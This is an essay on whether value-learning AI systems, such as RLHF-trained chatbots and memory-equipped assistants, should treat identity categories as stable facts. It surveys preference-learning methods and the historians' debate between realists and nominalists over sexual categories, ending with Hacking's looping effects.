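# Should value-learning systems treat social identity categories as stable facts about people?

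## What value-learning systems do and where identity categories enter them

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies systems which infer people's preferences or values from their choices, ratings or words and act on the result, instead of pursuing goals that a programmer wrote down in full. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and personal assistants all do some version of this. Many of them also handle identity categories, which are socially recognised kinds of person, such as a race, a gender, a sexual orientation, a caste or a nationality. These categories are useful because people who share one often share experiences and sometimes tastes. But individuals move between them, governments redraw them, and scholars disagree about whether some of them existed before modern societies named them. A system that relies on such categories has to assume something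 about how stable they are, even if nobody states the assumption.

### From choices to scores

Most value-learning methods follow the same three steps. The system observes people choosing or rating things, fits a function (called a reward or utility function) that gives higher scores to the outcomes people seem to prefer, and picks actions that should score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find this pattern in inverse reinforcement learning (which infers goals from watching behaviour), in the training of chatbots on human feedback, and in recommender systems, many of which assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one that user finds most rewarding.

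People choose inconsistently, so the fitting step needs a model of error. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random; as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best. With only two options, a and b, and U standing for expected utility, the formula reduces to

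P(a over b) = σ(β · [U(a) − U(b)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If β is 1 and two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will pick the first about 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if they score 102 and 101. In statistical terms, pairwise comparisons can identify only differences in reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A system that learns this way can learn that someone prefers one answer to another, but not whether they thought either was good.

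Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the method, people say which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so people don't have to judge every answer. In an early demonstration, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

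Training no longer relies only on comparisons. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that conversational RLHF data made up the vast majority of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic has since added documents about the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and examples that explain why one answer is better than another.

### Learning one person's tastes

Training on many raters' comparisons produces one model for everybody. To learn a single user's tastes, assistants keep a memory of past conversations. As *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes, the system writes notes from the conversation history, stores them outside the model, retrieves those that seem relevant to a new question, and adds them to the text from which the model produces its answer. For example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account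 when the same user asks what to eat for lunch (OpenAI, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*). Users state some of their preferences outright, and the system infers others from habits, such as always asking for code in Python (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Commercial AI assistants now usually remember their users. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) list seven assistants with memory, and all but Mistral's turn it on by default. They tested five of them in June and July 2026 and found that the assistants stored demographic details along with facts about health and family. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. For 57% of the participants, the entries included details of social identity, a broad category in European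 data-protection law. About 54% had at least one entry in the law's specially protected class, which includes race, religion, sexual orientation and health, though most of those entries concerned health.

Giving a model more information about a user does not reliably produce answers that the user likes better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to a personal profile (age, occupation, location, tastes, recent events) and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer written with the profile in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%. Under instructions to use personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs in which the profile changed the answer substantially, so the results provide little evidence about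 questions where it makes hardly any difference.

Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, and they chose the same side only 68% of the time. Some of the inconsistency is presumably the noise that β is meant to account for, but some could be a real change of mind. A method that fits one fixed reward function cannot separate the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, among other things, that the standard approach assumes preferences are static.

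Designers of memory systems allow for change. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the current version continually updates a summary of the user, who can also mark a detail as outdated. In *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat revision as a separate skill, deciding whether to keep, add or modify an entry, and report that even the strongest models reach a performance ceiling on it. So the user's values always need to be distinguished from the assistant's model of them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give each its own variable, partly to study value lock-in, in which values stop changing because a system keeps reinforcing those it learned earlier.

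### Three ways in for an identity category

The most obvious use of a category is as evidence about a person. Engineers give the model someone's categories as input and have it predict that person's judgments, a technique called demographic conditioning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, apply it to the question of whether a given reader will find a piece of text offensive. They break each verdict into three parts:

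individual judgment = baseline + group shift + individual remainder

The baseline is how a broad public would judge the text, the shift is how far people with the person's demographic profile tend to differ from that baseline, and the remainder is everything about the person that the profile leaves out. In one example, most raters found a text inoffensive. The model estimated this baseline correctly, then added an upward shift for a Japanese rater because the topic was historically sensitive, and predicted "offensive", which matched the rater's answer.

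The system can use people's categories this way without asking for them. Angelina Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, describes methods that estimate race from a surname and an address, or gender from a name or a photograph, and each has its own pattern of error. The recorded label may not match how the person now identifies.

A category can also determine whose preferences a system averages together. Suppose that 60% of all raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons together will score A slightly higher, and the chatbot will give A to everyone. Now suppose half the raters come from each of two countries, and 90% of raters in the first and 30% in the second prefer A. Scoring by country would favor A in the first and B in the second. That respects the second country's majority, which the pooled score overrode, but overrides the 30%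 there who prefer A. The disagreements the system can register depend on which groups its designers choose. If they had split the same raters by age, they might have found a different disagreement or none.

Designers have a statistical reason to group people. In the terms Wang and colleagues use, averaging over n people divides the variance of the individual remainders by n but leaves the group's shared shift unchanged. A shared tendency too small to detect in one person's answers can therefore be clear in the average of fifty people's answers.

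Lastly, the category may be part of what the person cares about. Take a user who has changed her name and gender and wants an assistant to address her accordingly. Being recognised as a woman is itself her preference, rather than evidence of some other preference. A user who gets a poor lunch suggestion can ask for another, but an assistant that keeps using this user's former name (deadnaming) or calls her "he" (misgendering) has already done what she wanted it not to do. Angelina Wang counts both among the harms specific to gender, and notes that wrongly inferring someone's age does not do the same kind of damage. Averaging across women does not help much either, since this user may want to be addressed differently from most.

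### Four questions inside the word "stable"

To build their test, Tan and colleagues had a language model extract facts about users from real conversations. Their prompt lists identity under "stable personal background", along with occupation, education, location and possessions. A later prompt discards any entry that records only a background fact or an identity and not something the user likes. Both instructions are reasonable for a benchmark about tastes in musicians and programming languages. But people change jobs and move house, so "stable" cannot mean permanent here. It is not obvious what else it means, and the word covers at least four different questions.

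Membership in a category is stable if the same people stay in it over time. When someone's membership changes, their recorded label goes out of date. To measure stability, researchers have to question the same people more than once, because a group's share of the population can hold steady while individuals move in and out of it. According to Angelina Wang, age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually does not change but can depend on the context in which someone asks.

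Category boundaries are stable if the list of categories and the rules for belonging to them stay the same. The evidence is in old forms, statutes and questionnaires. The United States census used the category "Mulatto" from 1850 until 1920, and in 1997 the single category for Asians and Pacific Islanders became two. Such changes move people from one category to another though nothing about them has changed, so group averages from before and after a change describe different groups. Boundaries also vary by place. Wang points out that skin colour predicts a person's race differently in different parts of Latin America.

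Demographic conditioning depends on category membership continuing to predict the same preferences. Experiments test how informative a category is by comparing predictions made with it to predictions made without it. But a single experiment measures this only at one point in time, so showing that the link lasts requires repeating the comparison later with new data.

Another question is whether a category is transhistorical, meaning that it applies to people in all eras and societies, whether or not they had a word for it. The evidence is historical, but documents alone may not settle the question. Realists hold that societies find kinds of people and then name them, while nominalists hold that societies create those kinds by how they name and treat people. The two can therefore read the same court record and disagree about what it shows.

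A category can pass one of these tests and fail another. Age fails the membership test because everybody leaves each age after a year, though a system that has a person's date of birth can always calculate their current age. Age also has a strong claim to be transhistorical, because people had lived a certain number of years even where nobody counted them. Age brackets, however, vary. American employment law protects workers over 40 from age discrimination, while one popular test of bias in language models, which Wang criticises on this point, compares people over 60 with people under 60. Knowing that somebody is twenty may help predict their taste in music, but a prediction that worked in 1966 would do badly now.

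Nationality, in the sense of citizenship, has much more stable membership. Many people keep one nationality for life, and changes usually leave a legal record. But a nationality's boundaries can change without any action by the people who hold it. Soviet citizens, for example, lost that nationality when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Nationality in this sense is also not transhistorical, because it doesn't apply to societies that never had nation-states.

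Sexual orientation shows that whether a person stays in a category for life is a separate question from whether the category applies throughout history. If a man identifies as gay from eighteen to eighty, his stable membership is no evidence either way on whether the category fits anyone in the ancient world. Likewise, if historians established that every society has contained gay people, it would not follow that each individual keeps one orientation for life. The boundaries of the categories can also change without any change in people's desires, as when a questionnaire adds "asexual" to its list of answers. How well a category predicts preferences depends on which preference the system is predicting. A man's orientation is good evidence about whom he would like to date, but much weaker evidence about what he would like to eat.

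## What historical sources show about sexual categories in other eras

Historians have argued since the 1970s about whether "homosexual" and "heterosexual" describe people in every era or only people in modern societies. Both sides agree that men had sex with men in ancient Greece and medieval Europe. They disagree about whether those men were a distinct kind of person, and whether that kind is the one people now call gay. An engineer who builds a value-learning system on the assumption that sexual orientation is a permanent feature of humanity has taken a side in this debate, probably without knowing about it.

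### Realists and nominalists

John Boswell, a historian of medieval Europe, thought the argument about sexual categories repeated the problem of universals, which philosophers have debated since Plato and most intensely in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries (*Revolutions, Universals, and Sexual Categories*, 1989). The terms "realist" and "nominalist" (from the Latin *nomina*, "names") come from that older dispute, which concerned categories of every sort, not only kinds of people. The problem still arises in biology. If a biologist says that bats are more closely related to humans than to birds, a realist would take this as a discovery about nature, while a nominalist would take it as a convention that helps people organise information.

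Realists about sexual categories hold that "homosexual" and "heterosexual" name a difference that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, while nominalists hold that people see this difference in themselves because their society has taught them to. Boswell observed that few people hold either view absolutely. Most nominalists grant that some parts of sexuality exist without direction from society, and most realists grant that several systems of classification could describe the same facts.

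Boswell used gravity to show how extreme nominalists and realists could both go wrong. Objects fell before Newton, he argued, so a nominalist would be wrong to claim that gravity did not exist until then just because no earlier text mentions it. A realist would be wrong to cite Roman writing about *gravitas* as evidence that the Romans knew of gravity, because the word means heaviness, and people can notice that a stone is heavy without understanding why it falls. Boswell admitted that the comparison was incomplete, since physicists can say what gravity is, whereas scientists had no agreed account of human sexuality that a historian could look for in old texts.

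So he asked a narrower question, about what people in the past believed. He sorted their theories of sexuality into three types.

| Type | What the theory holds | An example from Boswell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone can desire either sex, and law, religion or personal circumstances determine what each person does | Plutarch's dialogue on love |
| B | People belong to two or more kinds, usually according to which sex they desire, even where society makes them hide it | Qusta ibn Luqa, a ninth-century writer on psychology |
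| C | One kind of desire is normal and all others are deviant | Writers who thought it abnormal for a man to take the receptive role with other men |

Type B is close to how most people now talk about sexual orientation. If some ancient or medieval writers held a Type B theory, the modern categories are not entirely new.

### The case for a modern invention

The sociologist Mary McIntosh (1968), in *Le rôle homosexuel*, the French edition of her essay "The Homosexual Role", proposed that homosexuality is a social role and not a condition that some people have. Anthropologists had described societies without the role, and she found no sign of it in England until towards the end of the seventeenth century. She also drew on the Kinsey reports, American studies of sexual behaviour from the 1940s and 1950s, in which much of the homosexual behaviour took place among people who did not occupy the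 role. International Socialism's *The roots of gay oppression* quotes her as saying that the label, among other things, provides a clear public threshold between permissible and impermissible behaviour.

The historian Robert Padgug applied the argument to ancient Greece in a 1979 essay, reprinted in Parker and Aggleton's *Culture, society and sexuality* (2007). He began with Polykrates, who ruled the island of Samos in the sixth century BC. The Greek historian Alexis listed the luxuries that Polykrates imported, and thought it remarkable that he had not sent abroad for women or boys, given his passion for males. A modern reader would not expect a man who desires males to send for women. Padgug inferred that for Alexis, a strong sexual appetite of any sort implied an appetite of every sort. He also claimed that all of Greek antiquity shared this attitude, but he cites only Alexis and two other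 texts, which is little evidence for so broad a claim.

Padgug's general thesis, which does not depend on Polykrates, is that homosexual behaviour may be universal but homosexual identity is modern. He argued that people stopped seeing a set of acts that anyone might commit and started seeing a type of person who commits them. In his account, this change began no earlier than the seventeenth century and was completed in the late nineteenth. He accepted biology as a precondition of human sexuality. He refused to call the Greeks bisexual, because the word adds a middle category to a scheme that, in his view, they did not have.

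The most famous version of the thesis comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The History of Sexuality*, he wrote that the old religious and civil codes treated sodomy as a category of forbidden acts, and the offender only as the person responsible for them. Nineteenth-century doctors, he argued, gave the homosexual a past, a childhood, a character and even a distinctive anatomy: "The sodomite had been a temporary aberration; the homosexual was now a species." Foucault dated the change to 1870, when the psychiatrist Carl Westphal published an article on "contrary sexual sensations".

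The classicist David Halperin preferred 1892, when "homosexuality" entered English according to the Oxford English Dictionary. Halperin (1986) explained in *One Hundred Years of Homosexuality* that doctors had previously written about "sexual inversion", meaning any reversal of the manners expected of one's sex. Its symptoms included desire for one's own sex, aggressiveness in women and, according to one expert, a fondness for cats in men. The new concept separated desire from manner, so an entirely masculine man could be homosexual.

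Halperin compared sexual taste to taste in food. Someone may prefer white chicken meat all his life without anyone concluding that he is a special type of human being. He argued that premodern people noticed differences in sexual taste and thought about them in much the same way. He also answered the gravity example by arguing that Newton's theory did not change how stones fell, but concepts in the human sciences help make up the reality they describe because people live by them. The philosopher Ian Hacking later called one form of this the looping effect.

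### What Greek writers noticed

Ancient Greek rules about sex are the nominalists' best evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Homosexuality* entry, the central distinction was between the active and the receptive role. A free man could take the active role without disgrace, but the receptive role was considered proper only for people of lower status: women, slaves, and youths who were not yet citizens. The idealised relationship between males paired a man in his twenties or thirties with an adolescent, and it was supposed to end when the younger one grew up. The regions of Elis and Boeotia celebrated love between males, while parts of Ionia had rules against it.

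So in Greek cities, role and rank mattered far more than whether a man's partner was male or female. Individual Greeks could still have noticed whom their neighbours desired. The same encyclopedia entry reports that Alexander the Great and the philosopher Zeno of Citium had a reputation for exclusive interest in males, although Greek authors treated such men as exceptions. Boswell compared this to skin colour, which determines a person's status in some societies and has no effect on it in others, but is visible to people in both.

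Boswell applied the same reasoning to Plutarch's dialogue on love, in which one speaker praises the lover of beauty who responds to excellence wherever he finds it, "without regard for any difference in physiological detail". The passage doesn't prove that the Greeks lacked categories based on the sex people desired, because the speaker is trying to win an argument. Boswell took his polemical tone as evidence that the opposite opinion had real support. Plutarch's dialogue belongs to a genre of debates in which one man defends love of women, another defends love of boys, and each finds the other's preference distasteful. A Greek poem from the same tradition ends, "one person likes one, another likes the other; I like both".

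Boswell's inference is fair, as people seldom argue at length against a view that nobody holds. But he could not learn from the tone alone what the opposing view was. Plutarch's opponents might have believed that men come in different kinds, or only that one of two pleasures is better. Halperin (2000), in *How to Do the History of Male Homosexuality*, favours something like the latter. The debaters present their preferences as choices that express their values, often admit that they can see the appeal of the other side, and do not regard a preference for males as a mark of difference or a threat to their masculinity. Halperin concludes that their position "is more like vegetarianism than homosexuality". A vegetarian may be strict and lifelong without being a separate kind of person. The comparison works well for the debates, but less well for a character in a Greek novel whom Longus describes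 as attracted to males "by nature".

Solana (2018) points out in *The Debate on the Origins of Male Homosexuality* that both historians also relied on the same speech in Plato's *Symposium* and drew opposite conclusions from it. In the speech, the comic playwright Aristophanes says that human beings were once round creatures with eight limbs and two sets of genitals, and that there were three sexes: male, female and androgynous. Zeus cut them all in half, and people have searched for their missing halves ever since. Men descended from an original male look for men, women descended from an original female look for women, and the descendants of the androgynes look for the opposite sex.

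Boswell read Aristophanes' speech in Plato's Symposium as an explanation of why some people are homosexual and others heterosexual, which implied that both conditions are exclusive and inborn. Plato may have meant the speech as a joke, but his audience had to know the distinction to understand it. Halperin objected that the myth produces three groups and does not put men who love men in the same class as women who love women, as the word "homosexual" does. He also objected that the men who love men in the myth do not simply desire men. Aristophanes describes them as fond of men while they are boys and as lovers of boys once they are men, which Athenians saw as two different roles at two stages of life.

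Boswell answered that the age gap cannot come from the logic of the myth, because two halves of one creature must be the same age. He attributed it to a general Athenian belief that all romantic love is directed towards the young, and noted that Aristotle recommended a gap of nineteen years between men and women. Boswell seems to be right that Plato could imagine people whose preference for one sex was innate and lifelong, but Halperin is also right that Plato did not sort those people into the two modern classes.

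### Sodomites in medieval Europe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person in the medieval period became a sodomite by committing certain acts. Someone who longed to commit them but never did was not a sodomite, and someone who had committed them was no longer one after repenting and vowing to stop. A man could also commit sodomy with a woman, and there are reports of courts putting people to death for sodomy with their own spouses. Many people today would say that a man who desired only men was gay even if he told no one and died a virgin, but he would not have been a sodomite under the medieval rule.

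Boswell replied that this rule was only one of several ideas at the time. Some clerics defined sodomy without reference to the sex of the partners, but others used *sodomita* only for men who preferred men. Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, thought some men were "naturally inclined" to desire other men. His teacher Albertus Magnus considered the desire a contagious disease, especially common among the rich, and recommended medicine for it. In the twelfth century, Alan of Lille wrote that some men embrace the masculine, others the feminine, and some both. These are all Type B theories or close to it, since each treats the desire as a feature of certain people. Boswell also found the Type A view. In an Anglo-Saxon life of Saint Eufrasia, who lived in a monastery disguised as a monk, the other monks are attracted to the handsome newcomer, and the storyteller doesn't treat this as surprising.

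These writers were theologians, poets and storytellers, and their beliefs may have had little to do with how most people behaved. The judicial records of Florence are far better evidence of behaviour. Halperin reports that between 1432 and 1502 the authorities formally incriminated as many as 17,000 people for sodomy, most of them male, in a city of 40,000. Two out of every three men who reached forty in that period had faced the charge at least once. Among those indicted, about 90% of the partners whom Florentines classed as passive were eighteen or younger, and 93% of the active ones were nineteen or older. Most of the active partners were also younger than thirty to thirty-five, the age at which Florentine men usually married.

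Some of the accusations were presumably false, but the figures still show how badly a modern category can fit another society. If a historian labelled every man in the records "homosexual" because of what he had done, the label would cover most of the men in the city, so it could not distinguish a minority with distinctive tastes. For many of them, it would record a stage of life before marriage. We would learn almost nothing from it about whom a man preferred, because the courts did not ask about that.

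### Missing words and misleading ones

Greek and Latin had no common words for "homosexual" and "heterosexual", as nominalists often point out, but this does not show that there were no such people. Qusta ibn Luqa, writing in Arabic in the ninth century, listed twenty ways in which people differ psychologically. One was that some men are disposed towards women, some towards other men, and some towards both. Boswell notes that Qusta had no terms for these groups and had to use a roundabout phrase for men who desire men. Halperin gives a much later example in the book version of *One Hundred Years of Homosexuality*. The English writer J. R. Ackerley, who was attracted to men, recalled that when a friend asked him in about 1918 whether he was "homo or hetero", he had never heard either word.

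As Solana recounts, Boswell admitted that the lack of a Greek word for this distinction troubled him, because the Greeks had a large vocabulary for sexual practices and clearly didn't mind classifying them. The most likely explanation is that the distinction mattered less to them than whether someone was married, chaste, or of high rank. The missing word is evidence of what the Greeks found important, but it doesn't show how many of them would fit the modern definition.

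A familiar word in an old text can have a different meaning from its modern one. When Shakespeare's Romeo complains that Juliet's beauty has made him "effeminate", he means that love for a woman has softened him and made him less fit to fight. Halperin traces this meaning back to antiquity, when Greek authors described the typical adulterer as having scented hair, eye make-up and heavy rings. A historian who searched old texts for effeminate men in order to find gay men would therefore find many womanisers. Specialists also disagree about what some words meant. Plato's Aristophanes calls certain women *hetairistriai*, which Halperin treated as an exact synonym of a later, cruder term for women who have sex with women. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2003) objected that the root suggests women who are companions to other women.

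Even the Westphal article that Foucault picked as the birth of the homosexual is about something else. One of its main cases was a servant the police had arrested at a Berlin railway station in women's clothes. Halperin points out that the patient had felt a drive to dress as a woman since the age of eight and claimed never to have had sex with men. Westphal diagnosed "contrary sexual feeling" from the patient's gender style alone, which a psychiatrist today would not call homosexuality.

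Much of the dispute depends on how a historian defines the category. In 1980 Boswell defined gay people as those "conscious of erotic inclination toward their own gender as a distinguishing characteristic". To find such people in the past, a historian needs evidence of how they understood themselves. By 1989 he had dropped the requirement of consciousness and counted anyone whose erotic interest is directed mainly towards their own sex. Under this looser definition, it would be very surprising if ancient Athens had no gay people. Halperin did not really disagree. He wrote that modern scholars can obviously classify Greek behaviour in modern terms, but that he was interested in the terms the Greeks lived by.

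The same choice arises when an engineer adds sexual orientation to a user profile. In the thin sense, the entry means only that the user is mostly attracted to one sex, a description that may well apply in every era. If the system then uses the entry to predict the user's friends, politics or taste in clothes, it relies on the thicker meaning, and historical evidence indicates that this meaning varies between societies.

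### One great shift, or several models at once

Padgug and Foucault both described a change from one way of thinking to another. The literary critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick objected that old ways of thinking persist after new ones arrive. *Utopia and Castration* reports that she criticised Foucault for "a unidirectional narrative of supersession", in which the category of the homosexual replaces that of the sodomite. She argued that several inconsistent models of sexuality coexist in the present, and that people draw on all of them without noticing the contradictions.

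Modern usage illustrates her objection. By the modern definition, two men who have sex with each other are equally engaged in homosexual sex. But Halperin observes that many people, gay and straight, still regard an effeminate man as more homosexual than his masculine partner, as if the older distinction between roles still applied. Kinsey met men who considered themselves straight because they only took one role with other men, and he dismissed their reasoning as propaganda. People who use the same word in the same city may therefore have different categories in mind.

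By 2000 Halperin had reworked his position around Sedgwick's point. He acknowledged that some things persist through history, and identified four traditions older than the idea of homosexuality: effeminacy; the active role with a subordinate male; passionate friendship between equals; and inversion, in which a man takes on a feminine identity. Each has its own history, in some cases thousands of years long. The modern concept formed on top of them, which he thinks is why it is so hard to define. He has also argued, according to *Utopia and Castration*, that readers misunderstood Foucault, who was contrasting two styles of legal and medical writing and made no claim about whether people with a sexual identity existed before 1870.

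Boswell also changed his position. In a postscript to his essay, he wrote that he had been and remained "agnostic about the origins and etiology of human sexuality". He no longer thought "debate" was the right word, since many historians called themselves constructionists and none called themselves essentialists. He still believed that most Western societies had contained gay people in his thin sense, but he now allowed that societies might have constructed their sexual categories and still ended up with similar ones. He compared this to the way separate societies have produced democracies and aristocracies that differ in detail but deserve the same name.

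Later historians commonly accept that sexual categories have a history. Jonathan Ned Katz recalls in OutHistory's *Envisioning the World We Make* that his first book on homosexual history, in 1976, assumed that homosexuality stayed the same while society's response to it changed, and that he had abandoned this assumption by 1983. Cocks (2014) describes how "sexuality" itself emerged gradually in the West, from the eighteenth century onwards, as a separate subject that people could know about and build an identity on. That is a much slower process than a birth in 1870. Not all historians agree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2003 history by Louis Crompton as a notable essentialist work. Solana thinks that the choice between essentialism and constructionism described the quarrel poorly from the start. In her view, Boswell and Halperin differed mainly over how language relates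 to reality, and historians should accept that there is more than one legitimate way to write about the past.

### What each side feared

The argument was heated partly because it took place during the campaign for gay rights. Boswell warned that if the categories are inventions of particular societies, "there is no gay history", or at least none outside the few societies that invented them. A movement that had just begun to recover its past would then lose most of it. He also saw a present threat, since psychiatrists who offered to cure homosexuality seemed to many gay people to rely on a crude nominalist theory that a man who learned to think of himself as heterosexual would become so.

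Constructionists, by contrast, feared that accepting a natural division between heterosexual and homosexual people meant conceding that heterosexuality is the norm and that gay people will always be a minority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If history shows that other arrangements have existed, the present one is easier to question. Many constructionists distrusted sociobiologists who looked for an evolutionary explanation of homosexuality, because such an explanation would make current social categories seem unchangeable.

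These fears explain why people cared, but they are not evidence about Greeks or medieval monks. They are not reliable guides even to politics, since essentialism can serve radical ends and constructionism conservative ones, as *Utopia and Castration* notes. The claim that nominalism abolishes gay history also goes too far. Boswell himself observed in a footnote that historians of the United States routinely begin with the colonies, before the country existed, and nobody objects as long as they explain the connection. Halperin, a nominalist, wrote the same sort of history in his account of four traditions.

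### The hijras of South Asia

Categories are hard to apply across present-day cultures as well as across centuries. Most hijras in India were raised as boys, but they live as neither men nor women in the usual sense. The anthropologist Serena Nanda describes theirs as an institutionalised third gender role. According to Parker and Aggleton's summary of her study, hijras often face stigma and abuse, but Indian society also gives them a recognised place because it credits them with special spiritual powers. Nanda used their example to question Western assumptions about cross-dressing and transgender identity.

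An English-speaking writer translating "hijra" might try "transgender woman", "eunuch" or "gay man". Each translation captures something true of some hijras and drops the rest. Being a hijra also involves belonging to a hijra community and having the religious standing that goes with it, so a person in Canada could have the same feelings about their gender without being a hijra. A realist may still be correct that hijras are the Indian form of something universal, people whose sense of their own gender does not match how others raised them. That is a thin claim, like the one Boswell ended up making about gay people. If a form offered only "male", "female" and "transgender", a hijra could tick the third box, but the form would still leave out most of what the role involves.

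Nanda had a large advantage over historians of Greece because she could ask the people she studied whether a Western term fitted them.

### Who left the records

Historians depend on written records, and the people who wrote them were not a representative sample. In Europe, Halperin points out, nearly all the surviving statements of the form "I prefer males" come from conventionally masculine men of high status, who could say so without shame because they spoke as the senior partner. Almost no such statements survive from their younger partners or from the men whom others called inverts. Inversion was shameful, so people attributed it to their enemies rather than to themselves. One of the fullest descriptions of London's "molly houses", taverns where effeminate men gathered in the early eighteenth century, comes from Samuel Stevens, a campaigner for moral reform who went there in 1725 to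 expose them. He recorded that the men curtsied, imitated women's voices and went off in couples "to be married, as they called it". His account is good evidence that the men had a shared culture with its own customs, but a poor guide to what they believed about themselves.

Women are even harder to find in the sources. Boswell discusses a tenth-century Jewish philosopher, Saadia Gaon, who contrasted men's affection for their wives with their passion for other men, and notes that Saadia did not mention what the wives felt. For early Greece, the Bryn Mawr Classical Review cites a short poem by Anacreon whose punchline may be that a girl from Lesbos prefers another girl. If that reading is right, Greeks connected the island with love between women centuries before the Roman authors whom Halperin treated as the first to comment on it. But the poem is a joke written by a man, and scholars dispute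 both its text and its meaning.

Historians can use records like these to establish that certain acts took place, what the law punished, and which distinctions at least one writer could draw. One clear example can refute the claim that nobody in an era could think in a certain way, and Boswell's evidence is strongest when used for this purpose. Showing that a way of thinking was common takes much more evidence than a handful of philosophers and poets can provide.

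Even a long and candid first-person account may not settle how its author saw himself. In the sixteenth century, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne wrote about his dead friend Étienne de La Boétie in terms that a modern reader might take for a declaration of romantic love. He could explain his love only by saying, "Because it was he, because it was I." Halperin argues that Montaigne could publish this without embarrassment because his readers knew an honourable tradition of friendship between equals, which they kept apart from sex. Montaigne wrote openly about his sexual peculiarities elsewhere in the *Essays*, so shyness does not obviously explain why he left sex out here. We cannot tell from the essay whether he felt any desire for La Boétie or what he would have made of the question.

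## Whether a constructed category can be a stable fact

A category that a society constructed can still be a fact about a person. Societies also construct money, and a bank balance determines what its owner can buy even though it exists only because people accept it. Calling a category constructed explains how it came to exist but doesn't settle how long it will last, what it predicts or whether the people in it can leave. Engineers therefore can't conclude from the historians' quarrel alone that a system should never treat a constructed category as a fact about someone.

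People also use "constructed" both for changes that ideas cause in a person and for changes in how others see that person. The philosopher Rachel Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, gives the example of a woman who sees images of the ideal female figure, decides she is too fat and loses weight. Her weight loss is real even though ideas caused it. By contrast, an early Miss World may look plump in an old photograph by today's standards, although the photograph hasn't changed. When a society's ideas about women or about a caste alter what people in that category study, earn or eat, the result is like the weight loss, and a system that predicts what people want has good reason to account for it.

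### How a diagnosis changed its patients

*Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) describes how people can change in response to being classified by experts, who then have to revise the classification or their beliefs about it. Hacking called this the looping effect, and his first example was multiple personality, a diagnosis for patients who seemed to have several distinct personalities.

A few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970, and more and more unhappy people developed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was seventeen, and therapists were drawing out further personalities ("alters") as part of the treatment. They also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which patients had supposedly repressed, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1983 Hacking said that there could never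 be "split bars" for multiples in the way that there were gay bars, but he went to his first one in 1991.

A new word could not have done all this by itself. Hacking's account has five elements, which act on one another:

- the classification, multiple personality disorder;
- the people, unhappy and unable to cope, who received the diagnosis;
- the institutions, including clinics, a professional society, weekend courses for therapists and the television talk shows of Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera;
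- the knowledge, meaning whatever experts and the public took to be true, such as the claim that 5% of the population had the condition;
- the experts, who produced that knowledge, judged it and used it in treating patients.

In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) describes a process in which experts introduce and name a concept, then classify certain people under it and treat them accordingly. Some of those people come to identify with the category, knowingly or not, and acquire new characteristics that set them further apart from others. The experts revise their concept to fit, and the process can start again. For example, when psychiatrists renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder", they stopped expecting patients to arrive with several separate personalities, and patients stopped presenting that way.

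A rise in diagnoses is weak evidence of looping, because doctors may have learned to recognise a condition they used to miss. The change in symptoms is harder to explain that way, especially their retreat once therapists expected something else. But Hacking's evidence is a history, not an experiment, so it lacks a comparison group. He does mention a sceptical doctor in Ontario who, when a patient announced that she had multiple personality, asked to see her health insurance card and told her, "This is the person I am treating, nobody else." Hacking offers the plausible conjecture, but no evidence, that a patient whom this doctor convinced would probably become a very different person from one whose doctor believed in the diagnosis.

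### Two sentences about 1955

In a 2006 essay for the London Review of Books, Hacking separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that "In 1955 this was not a way to be a person", but in 1985 it was. The second claim means that nobody in 1955 experienced themselves as a multiple or dealt with friends, employers and counsellors on that basis, but by 1985 people did.

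Hacking accepted two claims about multiple personality: (A) there were no people with multiple personalities in 1955 but many in 1985, and (B) living and understanding oneself as a multiple was a way to be a person in 1985 but not in 1955. He knew that A would be disputed. Believers in the diagnosis reject it because they think such people existed in 1955 and doctors failed to diagnose them. Sceptics reject it because they think there were no real multiples in 1985 either. Both groups can accept B because it leaves open whether the diagnosis was medically sound.

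He then applied the same two sentences to what he called high-functioning autism, using the dates 1950 and 2000. His typical case was an autistic child who grew up to have full or nearly full use of language and some remaining eccentricities. He thought A was "absolutely false" in this case. Autism almost certainly has biological causes, so there were presumably such people in 1950, though others probably regarded them as "retarded" or worse. By contrast, he saw multiple personality as a "transient mental illness", meaning one that exists only at certain times and places.

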